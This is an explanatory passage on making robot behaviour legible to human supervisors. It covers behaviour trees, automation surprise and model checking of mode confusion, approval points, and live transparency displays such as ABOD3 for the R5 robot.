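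Ögren and Sprague define these nodes mathematically. Let *x* be the state of the robot and its surroundings. A tree *Tᵢ* is a pair (*uᵢ*, *rᵢ*), where *uᵢ*(*x*) is the command that the tree would give and *rᵢ*(*x*) is success, failure or running. If *T₀* is a sequence of *T₁* and *T₂*, then

- *u₀*(*x*) = *u₂*(*x*) and *r₀*(*x*) = *r₂*(*x*) if *r₁*(*x*) is success;
- *u₀*(*x*) = *u₁*(*x*) and *r₀*(*x*) = *r₁*(*x*) otherwise.

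For a fallback, the first line applies if *r₁*(*x*) is failure. In both cases the combination is another pair of the same kind, so a designer can use a whole tree as a branch of a larger one. A branch only has to report its own result and needs no information about what runs before or after it.

### The survey mission as a tree

Here is the same underwater mission as a small behaviour tree, with children listed from top to bottom instead of left to right. The clock measures the time since the last position fix.

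- **Sequence: complete the mission**
  - **Fallback: make sure the survey is complete**
    - Condition: survey complete?
    - Action: survey the area
  - **Fallback: make sure the position is recent**
    - Condition: clock under 200 seconds?
    - Action: surface for a fix
  - **Fallback: make sure the vehicle is at the waypoint**
    - Condition: at the waypoint?
    - Action: transit to the waypoint

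Suppose the software ticks the tree once a second. The survey is complete, the vehicle is travelling towards the waypoint, and the clock stands at 199 seconds. On this tick, the first two conditions succeed and the third fails, so the transit action runs. One second later, the result is different:

1. The root ticks the survey branch. "Survey complete?" returns success, so the branch returns success and the root continues to the next one.
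2. The root ticks the position branch. "Clock under 200 seconds?" now returns failure, so the fallback ticks "surface for a fix". The vehicle starts to climb, and the action returns running.
3. The position branch returns running, so the root does the same and stops there. It never ticks the waypoint branch, and the transit ends.

Each later tick takes the same route until the fix arrives and the clock restarts. The second condition then succeeds, the tick reaches the waypoint branch again, and the transit resumes.

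Surfacing can interrupt the transit because it comes earlier in the same sequence, although nothing in the tree links the two directly. It cannot interrupt the survey, which comes before it. If the survey takes more than 200 seconds, the vehicle will surface as soon as the survey ends and only then begin its transit. A supervisor could work this out from the order of the branches. Moving the position branch to the top would let it interrupt the survey as well.

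The tree relies on stored information that it does not display. For example, if "survey complete?" checked only whether the vehicle was still inside the survey area, the result could change as the vehicle left, so the software has to record that the survey has finished. Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, handle a similar problem. When their vehicle detects a leak, the software sets a variable to abort the mission, and the vehicle drops a weight and rises. The leak might stop as the water pressure falls, but the variable keeps its value, so the vehicle continues to the surface instead of resuming its mission.

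Turning settings into branches can also expose gaps in a plan. In the previous section's example, PeriodicSurface times out after 600 seconds without a signal. In a tree, the planner could make the surfacing action fail after 600 seconds by using a decorator, a node that changes the result of its single child. But the position branch would then fail too, the root would stop there, and the vehicle would never resume its transit. To copy PeriodicSurface, the planner would need to add a third child to that branch, perhaps named "continue with the old position", that restarts the clock and returns success. A reader could then see that the vehicle may dive without a fix.

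The tree above runs one action at a time, so the vehicle stops its transit in order to surface, whereas the helm can combine the transit with the climb. A planner who wanted the tree to do both at once would need a parallel node, which ticks all its children.

Real missions need many more nodes, but planners can add detail without changing the upper levels. Sprague and colleagues begin with a general tree that checks, in order, whether the vehicle is safe, whether it has permission to continue, whether its mission is up to date and whether the mission is complete. They then expand each part, for instance by adding checks for leaks, excessive depth and a stuck propeller to the safety branch. A supervisor who knows only the general tree would still understand that safety comes before permission and permission before the survey.

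### What each form shows and hides

| | Mode hierarchy | State machine | Behaviour tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | The current mode and the tests that define it | The current state and what can follow it | The current action, its purpose and its priority |
| Adding a general interruption | A new mode, with tests that take precedence over the others | An arrow from every state | One branch ahead of the others |
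| Where an interruption can hide | In flags and utility functions outside the mode blocks | In the code of individual states | In any condition that the tick reaches first |

Iovino and colleagues use the number of items in the drawing as a rough measure of readability. For *M* actions, they estimate that a typical tree has 7*M* − 1 nodes and links. A state machine with a selector has 5*M* + 4, plus *M* − 1 for each state that can interrupt all the others. With ten actions, a tree would have 69 items. A state machine would have 54 with no such interrupting states, 72 with two and 99 with five, so the tree is the smaller drawing only if there are at least two. A hierarchical state machine built to behave exactly like the tree would need about 357 items by the same estimates.

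When Iovino and colleagues added battery charging to the cube robot, the drawings of the tree and the state machine each needed eight changes. The tree's changes were all in one branch and its connection to the rest, while in the state machine every existing state gained an arrow. After they also added an emergency shutdown, reversing the priority of the two interruptions meant swapping two branches of the tree, but editing the code of every state in the machine.

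These figures describe the drawings rather than how well people understand them. Iovino and colleagues acknowledge that readability is hard to quantify and often subjective, and experiments with human readers are a better test. They also concede that control in a tree can jump to a distant branch, because every tick starts from the root and a condition anywhere ahead of the current action can interrupt it. They therefore expect operators to need more training to follow a tree than a state machine, although software that highlights the running branch would help.

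A tree can also be easy to read and still have a fault that is hard to notice. In one example from Iovino and colleagues, a robot must be at the delivery point with a cube in its hand before it puts the cube down. If the tree checks the location first, the robot drives to the delivery point, finds that it has no cube and sets off to fetch one. As soon as it moves, the location check fails and the robot turns back. It repeats this until someone intervenes or it reaches a limit on the number of ticks. Every node has a clear name and works correctly, so a reader would find the loop only by tracing several ticks in order.

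Some designers combine state machines and behaviour trees. Iovino and colleagues describe a system that puts a behaviour tree inside each state of a state machine. People control the switches between a few broad modes, while the trees handle interruptions within each mode. This could suit a supervisor who mainly needs to know which phase the mission has reached, but anyone investigating an unexpected movement would have to read both the state machine and the behaviour tree.

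### What is happening and why

A mode name can show a supervisor what the robot is doing without showing why. "Active:Returning", for example, doesn't include the reason for the return.

Behaviour trees partly solve this problem if the designer names every branch after its purpose. Ögren and Sprague give the example of a robot that fetches objects. When the robot is driving towards an object, an operator can read up the tree to learn that it must be near the object to grip it, and must grip the object to bring it to its goal. In the survey tree, the vehicle surfaces to make sure that its position is recent, which it needs to complete the mission.

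Planning software can produce trees with this structure through a method called backchaining. The software starts from the goal and finds an action that achieves it. It then adds the conditions that must hold before the action can start, finds actions that achieve those conditions, and so on. Each action ends up beside the condition it is meant to make true, so the tree shows each action's purpose.

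The purpose of surfacing is the same at 199 seconds as at 200, so it does not explain why the vehicle surfaced when it did. For that, the supervisor also needs to know which condition had just failed. The tree contains that condition, but a printed copy cannot show when it failed. The failure may itself have a cause outside the tree, such as an operator's message. The supervisor also relies on the designer to name branches accurately, because the software does not check whether a branch named "make sure the position is recent" does that.

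Planners can also build causes into modes. In Bravo, the end of the survey and an operator's recall both set RETURN to true. A planner could instead use two variables and declare two modes under Returning. The text would then read "Active:Returning:SurveyDone" after a completed survey and "Active:Returning:Recalled" after a recall. This solves the problem for causes the planner has anticipated, but each additional cause needs another variable and mode.

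A more serious objection is that behaviours can still compete within one mode. The sudden 60-degree turn in the previous section's invented example could happen entirely within "Active:Surveying", and the text would not show it.

The mode still narrows the search, since a supervisor who knows that only two behaviours can run in "Active:Surveying" need only consider those two. The planner could also declare a separate mode for avoiding other vessels, triggered by a distance test. In the invented example, a threshold of 94 metres would change the mode at about the moment the vehicle turned. But that number depends on the weights and scores. If someone changed either and forgot to update the threshold, the mode would change too early or too late, and the supervisor would be worse off than with no label.

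Alternatively, the planner could let only collision avoidance run in the new mode. The reason for the turn would be clear, but the vehicle could no longer find a heading that suits both behaviours. Basic behaviour trees have the same limitation, because they run one action at a time. A designer could put the weighted scoring inside a single action, but a reader of the tree would then see only that action's name. Legible structure therefore works best when the robot chooses between distinct activities, such as surveying and surfacing, and helps less when its movement is a compromise between behaviours.

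### Trees and language models

Since large language models became widely available, researchers have used them to write behaviour trees that people would otherwise write by hand. Some models write a tree before the robot starts. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez et al., 2025) cites LLM-BRAIn and BTGenBot, which generate trees from instructions in ordinary language. *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents* (2026) continues this work. *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026) cites BTGenBot-2, a 2026 system that generates trees with small language models.

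A planner can inspect a generated tree the same way as a handwritten one, by reading the branches, tracing some ticks or running a simulation. Formal checks are also possible. The planner does not need to understand how the model produced the tree, because the robot will follow the tree, not the model. However, a clear tree may still be wrong. If the model left out the 600-second limit on surfacing, every remaining branch could look sensible, and the planner would notice the omission only by comparing the tree with the intended mission.

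Other systems change the tree while the robot is working. According to Chekam and colleagues, BETR-XP-LLM combines a planner with a language model to handle unexpected failures, and gives its reasoning to operators. Changing the tree could help a robot recover from an unforeseen problem, but it weakens one of the main benefits of a readable mission. A supervisor who studied the tree before launch would have an outdated copy after the first change, and would need to receive and read each new version.

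Chekam and colleagues took a third approach, in which the model selects behaviours from a tree that people have designed. A user types a command such as "Track the person with a phone". The model, GPT-4o, interprets it and activates the relevant part of the tree or calls one of the robot's basic commands. The researchers tested the system on a small drone and a four-legged robot in 20 scenarios, with ten runs of each. They scored whether the model understood the command, whether the software activated the right module and whether the robot completed the task. The average score was about 94 per cent. Commands to turn or move for a set number of seconds scored lowest, at 80 per cent.

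These scores measure how well the robot carried out commands, not how well a person could follow its decisions, despite the word "interpretable" in the paper's title. An observer can read the tree, see which modules the model can activate and check a log of the active nodes. The model's interpretation of the command is harder to inspect. The model scored only 70 per cent on understanding for the least successful movement commands, and a log could correctly record the resulting action without showing that the user had asked for something else.

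The model also makes some choices inside a behaviour. In the tracking task, an object detector finds the people in the camera image, and the model decides which of them the user meant. The tree would show the same tracking behaviour even if the model chose the wrong person, so the supervisor would have to compare the user's command with the camera image to find the mistake.

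## Restricting and checking transitions in advance

Even when a mission is easy to read, the supervisor still has to learn every transition in it. Some engineers prefer to reduce the number of surprising transitions, either by finding them before launch or by limiting when the robot may change behaviour. The idea comes largely from research on airline cockpits, where pilots supervise autopilots that can change mode on their own.

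### Automation surprise and mode confusion

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system behaves in a way its operator does not expect. One common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator is mistaken about which mode the system is in. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list questions that pilots typically ask, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" They found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot's mental model has gaps, and feedback about the automation's present and future activity is weak. A behaviour-based vehicle far from its supervisor can easily meet all three conditions.

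Pilots in these studies usually noticed a misunderstanding from how the aircraft moved, not from the displays. By the time an aircraft has flown through its target altitude, there may be little time to recover. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, attribute part of the problem to flexibility. Each additional mode gives operators another option but also requires them to know more about the system and spend more attention tracking it.

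In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) describes an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. One captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and had armed altitude capture, the function that stops the climb at a chosen height. Near that height, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture, since the new mode now performed that function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which put the autopilot back into a climbing mode with nothing armed to end the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute, he remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

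The captain had armed the function correctly. According to Rushby, the only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable was a small window that changed from "ALT" to blank.

### Searching for mismatches

Model checking automatically searches every state that a system can reach, given a description of its states and transitions. Rushby's method uses two such descriptions, one of the machine and one of the operator's beliefs about it. The model checker applies the same events to both and looks for a reachable state in which they disagree. The search covers every sequence of events, which a limited number of test flights cannot do, but only in a much simplified model.

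The underwater mission from the previous section, reduced to its Survey, Transit and Surface modes, can serve as an example. Suppose the supervisor knows every transition among them except the one from Surface back to Transit after 600 seconds without a fix, and so expects the vehicle to stay at the surface until it gets a fix. The search starts with both descriptions in Survey, tries each possible event, and notes any new pair of modes. It then does the same from each new pair until no more appear. The shortest sequence that leads to a disagreement has three events.

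| Event | Vehicle's mode | Mode the supervisor expects |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Survey | Survey |
| Survey complete | Transit | Transit |
| Fix due | Surface | Surface |
| 600 seconds without a fix | Transit | Surface |

Three modes in each description make nine possible pairs, but only the four in the table are reachable. The last of these is a mismatch. A supervisor who sent a boat to collect the vehicle at that moment would be sending it to empty sea. If fixes are due every 200 seconds, the vehicle would soon surface again and the supervisor's belief would become correct by accident. A few trial missions with good satellite reception would not reveal the problem.

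The planner could teach the supervisor about the limit, display the current mode, or remove the limit. Removing the limit would make the two descriptions match, but a vehicle with a broken satellite receiver would then wait at the surface indefinitely. The search finds the mismatch but does not show which remedy is best.

### How a repair can create another surprise

Rushby applied the method to a simplified version of the autopilot. He described the machine with two variables, one for its mode (climbing, levelling off or holding) and one for whether altitude capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot expected the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. The pilot's belief was correct if this third variable was true whenever altitude capture was armed or the autopilot was levelling off, and false otherwise.

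The search found a violation in 0.24 seconds. It was the same sequence as in the simulator, in which the pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot selects a new climb rate. Leveson and Palmer had already found this fault by hand and proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft had levelled off. When Rushby made this change and repeated the search, it found that pressing the altitude-hold button during a climb would now disarm altitude capture without the pilot expecting it.

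Rushby reversed that part of the repair and found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button again during levelling-off, the function would disarm but the aircraft would still level off. He made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and the next search found no mismatch in any of the seven reachable states. The exercise shows that a sensible repair can introduce new surprises, and that checking each version takes only minutes once the description is written. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so the exercise does not show that the aircraft was safe after these changes.

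Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at any moment. He added a light showing whether altitude capture was armed, and assumed the pilot looked at it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after each action, though it could be wrong between actions. Rushby considered these errors unimportant because they did not make any of the pilot's actions surprising. They may matter more for a robot's supervisor, who can go a long time without acting and uses the same belief to decide whether to act.

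The description of the operator is the least certain part of the method, because nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Rushby suggests basing it on training material or on expectations that human factors specialists consider plausible. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, propose a formal procedure for generating the interface and the user manual, so that designers can work out what operators need to know instead of guessing what they believe.

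A supervisor might still forget a correct manual or be too busy to apply it, and Rushby acknowledges that his method does not cover problems of recall or attention. Researchers also disagree about whether to study one person's mental model at all. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) contrasts this approach with one that treats understanding as distributed across people and machines. Comparing one operator with one machine could miss, for example, a surprise caused by a colleague at another console.

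### Checking robot missions

Most recent checks of robot missions test whether the robot will obey stated rules, and they leave out the operator. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for checking behaviour trees. The user describes the tree and its surroundings, and writes the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. For each rule, the checker either confirms that it holds or produces a counterexample, which the program can draw as a series of pictures of the tree, one per tick.

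A small change in a rule's wording can change whether the rule holds. In one example, a drone on a grid moves north, south, east or west with no fixed plan. The rule that it will eventually reach its goal is false, because it could go back and forth forever, but the rule that it can always still reach its goal is true. A supervisor waiting for the drone to arrive needs the first, stronger rule, and a report that the mission "passed" would not show which rule the planner had checked.

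Serbinowska and colleagues also recreated a more complex drone mission from earlier research. They proved in about 87 seconds that the drone would stay within its height limits. They then checked whether it would always start to land when its battery was critical, and found that it would not. The tree contained nodes with memory, which resume the child that was running on the previous tick instead of starting again from the left. A navigation action triggered by a low battery could therefore keep running while the tree skipped the check for a critical battery. Someone reading the tree in the usual way would expect that check to take priority. The fault had gone unreported because the original specification did not require a check of the battery, and a proof covers only the rules it is given.

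The method can also find faults in trees that contain neural networks. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid. Neither network could steer the drone into an obstacle. The one with perfect accuracy on its training data always got the drone to its goal, unless the goal was itself an obstacle. With the other, which had 99.95 per cent accuracy, the drone could stop short of the goal and stay there, and a supervisor might think it was waiting for something.

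The main technical obstacle is the number of states, which multiplies with every variable and also depends on how the program represents the tree. When Serbinowska and colleagues counted each visit to a node as a separate step, a test tree with 263 nodes had about 2²²⁶ possible states, and checking one with 519 nodes exceeded the five-minute time limit. Treating each tick as a single step reduced the 263-node tree to about 2¹⁰ states, and the program could then check a tree with 2,055 nodes against one type of rule in a little over two seconds.

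That saving depends on having few variables, each with a limited range. To check the neural networks, the program first had to list their output for all 10,000 combinations of the drone's position and goal. The IvP Helm's weights and utility functions would be harder to handle because they can take far more values. A planner could replace exact distances with "near" and "far", but would lose the detail that determines when the vehicle turns.

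In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) use statistical model checking instead of exhaustive search. Their software simulates the system repeatedly until it has enough statistical evidence about whether a rule holds. This lets them model the behaviour tree together with the timers that trigger the robot's programs and the communication between those programs. They found faults in a robotic manipulation system and report that checking it takes less than a second, but they concede that the method can miss rare cases. Supervisors are also less likely to have seen rare transitions before, so the cases the method misses could be among the most surprising to them.

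Timing is another difficulty. *Safe-ROS* (2025) reports successfully checking an inspection robot's safety function, but the checker could not represent time explicitly, so the rule could require only that something happen "eventually". The checker also could not fully verify components that work with probabilities, such as image processing. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) instead describes generating behaviour trees from rules that can include time limits. The trees satisfy these rules by design, though the planner still has to choose the right rules.

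A transition can be correct and still puzzle an observer. Serbinowska and colleagues checked a Mars rover mission against the rule that the rover hibernates in a storm. The rule was false because low power takes precedence over hibernation. A planner might well accept that priority and prove a corrected rule, but a supervisor who knew only about the storm would still be just as surprised when the rover did not hibernate.

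Checks on modes also miss surprises within a mode, such as the sudden 60-degree turn in the earlier invented example. Rushby deliberately leaves out the details of what the machine does between mode changes, which keeps his models small.

### Exclusive control and soft transitions

Designers can also restrict the transitions themselves. In *The Director*, Sims, Houliston and colleagues (2023) describe software they developed for humanoid robots in RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. A module can declare which parts of the robot it needs, and it then runs only if it can control all of them. Walking and kicking each need both legs, so they can never run at the same time. If the robot requests both, the one with higher priority controls the legs and the other waits.

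Priority alone could make the robot start a kick in the middle of a step and fall over. The Director therefore supports "soft" transitions, in which one module prepares the robot for the next. A change from walking to kicking works as follows:

1. The robot is walking to the ball when another module requests a kick, which has higher priority.
2. The kick may run only when the robot is standing, so it cannot start yet.
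3. The Director looks for a lower-priority module whose declared effect is to make the robot stand, and finds a special version of the walking module.
4. This version finishes the walk cleanly and brings the robot to a standstill.
5. The kick's condition now holds, so it takes control of the legs.

Sims and colleagues designed this sequence for stability, but it could also help an observer, because the robot always stops before it kicks. The stop is an ambiguous cue if the robot also stops for other reasons. The Director can pass a module the reason it is running, for instance that a higher-priority module requires the robot to stand. Programmers use this information in the robot's software, but a display could also show it to a supervisor.

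The team won a game with the Director in each of two competitions, the 2022/2023 Virtual Season and RoboCup 2023 in Bordeaux. This is evidence that the design works in competition, but not that people could predict the robot's next move more accurately.

Exclusive control makes it easier to identify which module is responsible for a movement but, like fixed priority, it rules out compromise. This restriction suits a robot's legs better than a vessel with many acceptable headings, because half a step and half a kick do not make a useful movement.

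### Delays and hysteresis

A robot may also switch back and forth between modes because a measurement hovers around a threshold. Suppose a vehicle is in avoidance mode whenever another boat is within 94 metres. If successive readings are 95, 93, 95, 93 and 96 metres, the mode changes four times, although the boat has barely moved.

Hysteresis prevents this by using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. If the vehicle entered the avoidance mode at 94 metres but left it only at 110, the same readings would cause only one mode change. Leveson and Palmer, whom Rushby quotes, suggested that the autopilot might need hysteresis to avoid rapid "ping-ponging" between its modes. A planner could instead set a minimum time in each mode, such as 30 seconds.

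Both methods would keep the vehicle in this example off its survey line for longer than necessary. A delay before entering avoidance mode could also cause a collision, so the planner should delay only the exit. Hysteresis makes the current mode depend on the past. With the boat at 100 metres, the vehicle would be in avoidance mode if the boat had recently been within 94 metres, but not otherwise. A supervisor would see fewer transitions but need to know more of the vehicle's history to predict the next one.

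### Approval points

The strictest restriction is an approval point, where the robot may not change behaviour until the supervisor agrees. Goodrich and Boer (2003) discuss related policies in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, a study of adaptive cruise control for cars. Under management by exception, the automation continues until the operator notices a problem and stops it. Under management by consent, the operator agrees to a task of limited scope, and the automation clearly indicates its limits and when it stops. They recommend management by consent when operators cannot easily recognise the automation's limits, as is often the case for someone supervising a distant vehicle.

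They also distinguish mandatory changes of behaviour, which circumstances force, from discretionary ones, which seem desirable. A driver has to slow down when traffic does, but can choose whether to overtake. This distinction helps designers decide where to put approval points. A vehicle that has finished surveying one area could reasonably wait for permission before starting another, but not before turning away from a boat.

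An approval point needs little new software in the IvP Helm. The planner could add a run condition to the second survey that requires a variable named APPROVED to be true, and the supervisor could set that variable by message. The supervisor would then know about this transition in advance, because the vehicle could not make it without their approval.

A supervisor can know that a transition is about to happen without knowing whether it is a good idea. A bare request to start the second survey, for example, would not include the remaining battery charge or the first survey's findings. Supervisors with several vehicles might also start approving requests without reading them, and the approval step would then only add delay.

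Approval also depends on a working link and enough time for a reply. A vehicle that waits for an answer may drift, use up its battery or miss the event it was sent to observe. The planner can limit the wait, for example by letting the vehicle start the second survey if no reply arrives within 20 minutes. But if the link fails, the supervisor will not know whether the vehicle began the survey because it received permission or because the time limit passed.

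## Showing the robot's choice of behaviour as it happens

During a mission, a live display can show the supervisor which behaviour is in control. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, argue that robots should show their choice of behaviour directly. Their small tracked robot, R5, sends its decisions over WiFi, and a screen highlights the parts of its plan as they run.

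### The case for a live display

In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British research funder, published the Principles of Robotics. The fourth principle is that designers should not make robots that deceive vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) start from this principle in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*. They object to the suggestion, made in a commentary on the principles, that access to documentation could satisfy it, because users would then have to find, read and understand the documents. They also doubt that a robot should report only its own abnormal behaviour, because it may not recognise a mistake. They want information about the robot's goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability to be available at all times.

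A live display is likely to show the robot's decisions accurately because it uses the same events that control the robot, so no second program has to work out a plausible reason afterwards. It also needs no dialogue, which, as Wortham and colleagues point out, takes computing power to generate and time and attention to follow.

The display can also require little computing power. R5's planning software runs on a hobbyist microcontroller with 8 kilobytes of working memory. But adding transparency to a robot's behaviour often takes substantial effort and expertise, as Walker (2025) observes in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*. R5's designers wrote its planner to report every step, whereas a team with an existing robot might have to add that reporting to software that someone else wrote.

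### Drives and releasers

R5's plan consists of drives, each of which is a possible goal. Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019), in *Instinct*, define a drive as a list of five items, *D* = [*π*, *ρ*, *α*, *A*, *v*]:

- *π* is the priority.
- *ρ* is the releaser, a set of sensor conditions that must hold before the drive can run.
- *α* is the action or subplan that the drive carries out.
- *A* links the drive to the root of the plan.
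- *v* limits how often the drive can run.

On each cycle, the planner runs the drive with the highest priority among those whose releasers hold. A releaser works much like a run condition in the IvP Helm, but only one drive can be active in a cycle, so the robot's action is never a compromise between drives. If a higher-priority drive interrupts a subplan, the planner stores the last step it reached and can resume there later if the conditions for that step still hold.

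R5 searches an area for people, as a robot might do in a collapsed building or a commercial cold store. It has six drives.

| Drive | Releaser | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Close to an obstacle and not confirming a person's presence | Shuts down for a fixed time to save power |
| Protect Motors | Motor current reaches a threshold | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | Moving without scanning ahead | Scans for obstacles |
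| Detect Human | Far enough from the last confirmed person, near an obstacle and sensing heat | Moves and flashes lights to encourage the person to move about |
| Emergency Avoid | Corner sensors detect a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns |
| Roam | Not sleeping | Explores, steering around obstacles |

The robot can scan while it roams, even though only one drive is active at a time. The Moving So Look drive needs control only long enough to start the scan. Its releaser then becomes false, and Roam can continue.

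### How Sleep takes over

The table lists the drives from highest to lowest priority, but Sleep reaches the top only gradually. Its priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept. R5 can sleep only near an obstacle, because the designers did not want it to shut down in the middle of a floor, where someone could trip over it.

Suppose that Roam has a priority of 10, Emergency Avoid 20 and Detect Human 30, and that Sleep starts at 0 and rises by 10 points a minute. These numbers are invented, but R5 uses the same rules.

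| Time | Sleep's priority | Situation | Drive in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | 5 | Near a wall | Roam |
| 1:30 | 15 | In the open | Roam |
| 1:48 | 18 | Corner sensors detect a wall | Emergency Avoid |
| 3:06 | 31 | Confirming a person it met at 2:48 | Detect Human |
| 3:30 | 35 | Person gone, wall nearby | Sleep |

At 0:30, Sleep's releaser holds, but Roam has a higher priority. A minute later, Sleep outranks Roam but can't run because there is no obstacle nearby. At 1:48 there is an obstacle nearby, but Emergency Avoid still outranks Sleep. At 3:06, Sleep has the highest priority of the three drives whose other conditions hold, and only the rule against sleeping while confirming a person keeps it from running. Once the person has gone, Sleep takes control and the robot shuts down.

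An observer would see the robot approach a wall at 0:30 and keep moving, then approach one at 3:30 and stop with its lights off. The observer might think the battery had failed. A display that highlighted Sleep would correct that impression, but would not explain why the robot had ignored the first wall.

### From the planner to the screen

R5's planner is called Instinct. It reports on itself through callbacks, functions that a program runs automatically whenever a certain event occurs. Five of them report that an element of the plan is executing, has succeeded, has failed, has met an error or is still in progress. The sixth reports sensor checks. The information then reaches the screen in three steps:

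1. Each callback writes a line of text and sends it over WiFi, with the time in milliseconds.
2. A program on another computer, the Instinct Server, replaces the numbers that identify plan elements with readable names and stores the result.
3. A third program, ABOD3, draws the plan as a diagram and highlights elements as the planner uses them.

ABOD3 can show a live feed or synchronise a stored one with a video of the robot. An element flashes when the planner calls it, and frequent recent calls make it glow more brightly. It then dims over an interval that the user chooses, so recent calls stay visible for a while. Theodorou and colleagues say a planner of this kind may make thousands of calls a minute, too many to follow one by one. Users can therefore hide the lower levels of the plan. The version for R5's observers showed mainly the six drives.

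The brightest element is the one the planner has used most in the recent past, which may not be the one in control now. Roam, for example, runs much of the time, so it may still glow brightly just after Emergency Avoid has taken over. This could mislead someone who did not know the rule behind the brightness.

Reporting also slows the robot's decisions slightly. Wortham and colleagues could run the planner at 20 cycles a second when every element reported every event over WiFi, and at up to 40 when they reduced the reporting. They generally used eight in their experiments, so the slowdown made no practical difference to R5. It could matter more for a fast aircraft or a vehicle with a slower link.

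The live trace also helped the designers. R5 would sometimes hit an obstacle it should have avoided, and they could not easily reproduce the fault. Watching the robot without the trace had not revealed the cause, and neither drive's code would necessarily have looked wrong on its own. When they watched the robot and the trace together, they quickly found that two drives were interfering with each other.

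### A phone and a voice

ABOD3 needs a computer and a screen, and someone who meets a robot in a corridor will not have them. *Robots That Make Sense* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham, 2019) presents ABOD3-AR, a phone version that uses augmented reality, which adds graphics to the live camera image. The user draws a rectangle around the robot on the screen. The app then tracks the robot and draws its plan beside it, with a priority number next to each drive. Tapping a drive shows its subplan and hides the rest of the diagram to save space. Several phones can connect to the server at once.

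R5 can also speak. *The Muttering Robot* (Wortham and Rogers, 2017) proposes that a robot say aloud which behaviour it has chosen where a visual display is impractical or impossible. Like the display, the speech draws on the running plan, so the robot gives a commentary without having to hold a conversation.

Speech conveys information much more slowly than a diagram. The planner runs eight cycles a second, so it completes 16 during a two-second phrase, and the robot may have changed drive before the phrase ends. A spoken version must therefore leave out most events. It also gives a distracted listener no visible record to check. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham raises a different concern, that people might be more easily deceived by a talking robot than by a silent one.

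Neither version would help the supervisor of a distant underwater vehicle much, because one works only when the robot is in view of the phone's camera and the other only when the listener is within earshot. A ship's crew could use the ordinary diagram, as long as the vehicle could send enough data to keep it up to date.

### Displays for several behaviours at once

Highlighting suits R5 because only one drive controls the robot at a time. The IvP Helm combines behaviours, so its tools have to show more. Benjamin and Leonard (2010), in *MOOS-IvP Autonomy Tools Users Manual*, describe uHelmScope as a "run-time scoping window into the state of an active IvP Helm". It is a text display of the helm's status, its latest decision, a summary of the behaviours and selected values from the shared database.

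That would answer many of the questions in the earlier examples. A supervisor could check whether PeriodicSurface was active if a vehicle surfaced, or look up the mode if it turned for home. But the list of active behaviours would not explain the invented 60-degree turn to avoid a boat, because Transit and Avoid are active throughout and only the commanded heading would change.

A companion tool, uFunctionVis, draws the utility functions that the behaviours produce. Benjamin (2020) uses transit and collision avoidance as a teaching example of such competing functions. With both on screen, a supervisor could see that Avoid gave its best scores to headings well away from the boat, and that Transit favoured the original course. But to work out which heading would score highest overall, they would also have to weight the two functions and add them together. That is a reasonable task for an engineer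 testing a mission, but probably not for somebody watching four vehicles.

Behaviour trees also have live displays. *PyTrees Js*, a software library from splintered-reality updated in July 2026, draws a tree's state during a mission or a replay, with collapsible branches and a timeline. If a supervisor looks away and misses a highlight before it fades, the timeline can help them find out what happened.

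### Directing a teammate's attention

All these displays rely on someone looking at them. Designers can instead decide in advance which events a person must be told about. Archibald and colleagues, whose task labels and progress estimates are described in the first section, added this kind of notification to belief-desire-intention agents. These agents keep separate records of their beliefs about the world, their desires (what they should bring about) and their intentions (the desires they are currently acting on). The records are explicit and so easy to log.

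The designer writes rules of the form *ψ* ⇝ ⟨*e*, *I*⟩. When the agent's beliefs match the situation *ψ*, the software creates a new task *e* with the identifier *I*, unless the agent has already taken it on. The task can be to send a message, and one situation can trigger several tasks. The designer can change the rules without rewriting the agent's other plans.

In their example, a drone is collecting an object when its engine develops a fault. It abandons the flight, lands and parks. The belief that it has parked triggers a rule that makes the drone send its GPS coordinates to a human teammate, who can fetch it. The teammate does not have to be watching the screen.

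The rules cover only what the designer thought of. If a sensor fails instead of the engine, the drone returns to base, but the example has no rule for reporting that. The status label may not help either, because returning to base is one of the plans for the retrieval task, and the software marks a task as successful when its chosen plan finishes. On a plain reading of these rules, the label would be "success" even though the drone had come back without the object. Archibald and colleagues also checked that the belief "parked" always leads to the reporting task, but creating the task does not guarantee that the message arrives.

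### What a highlighted drive leaves out

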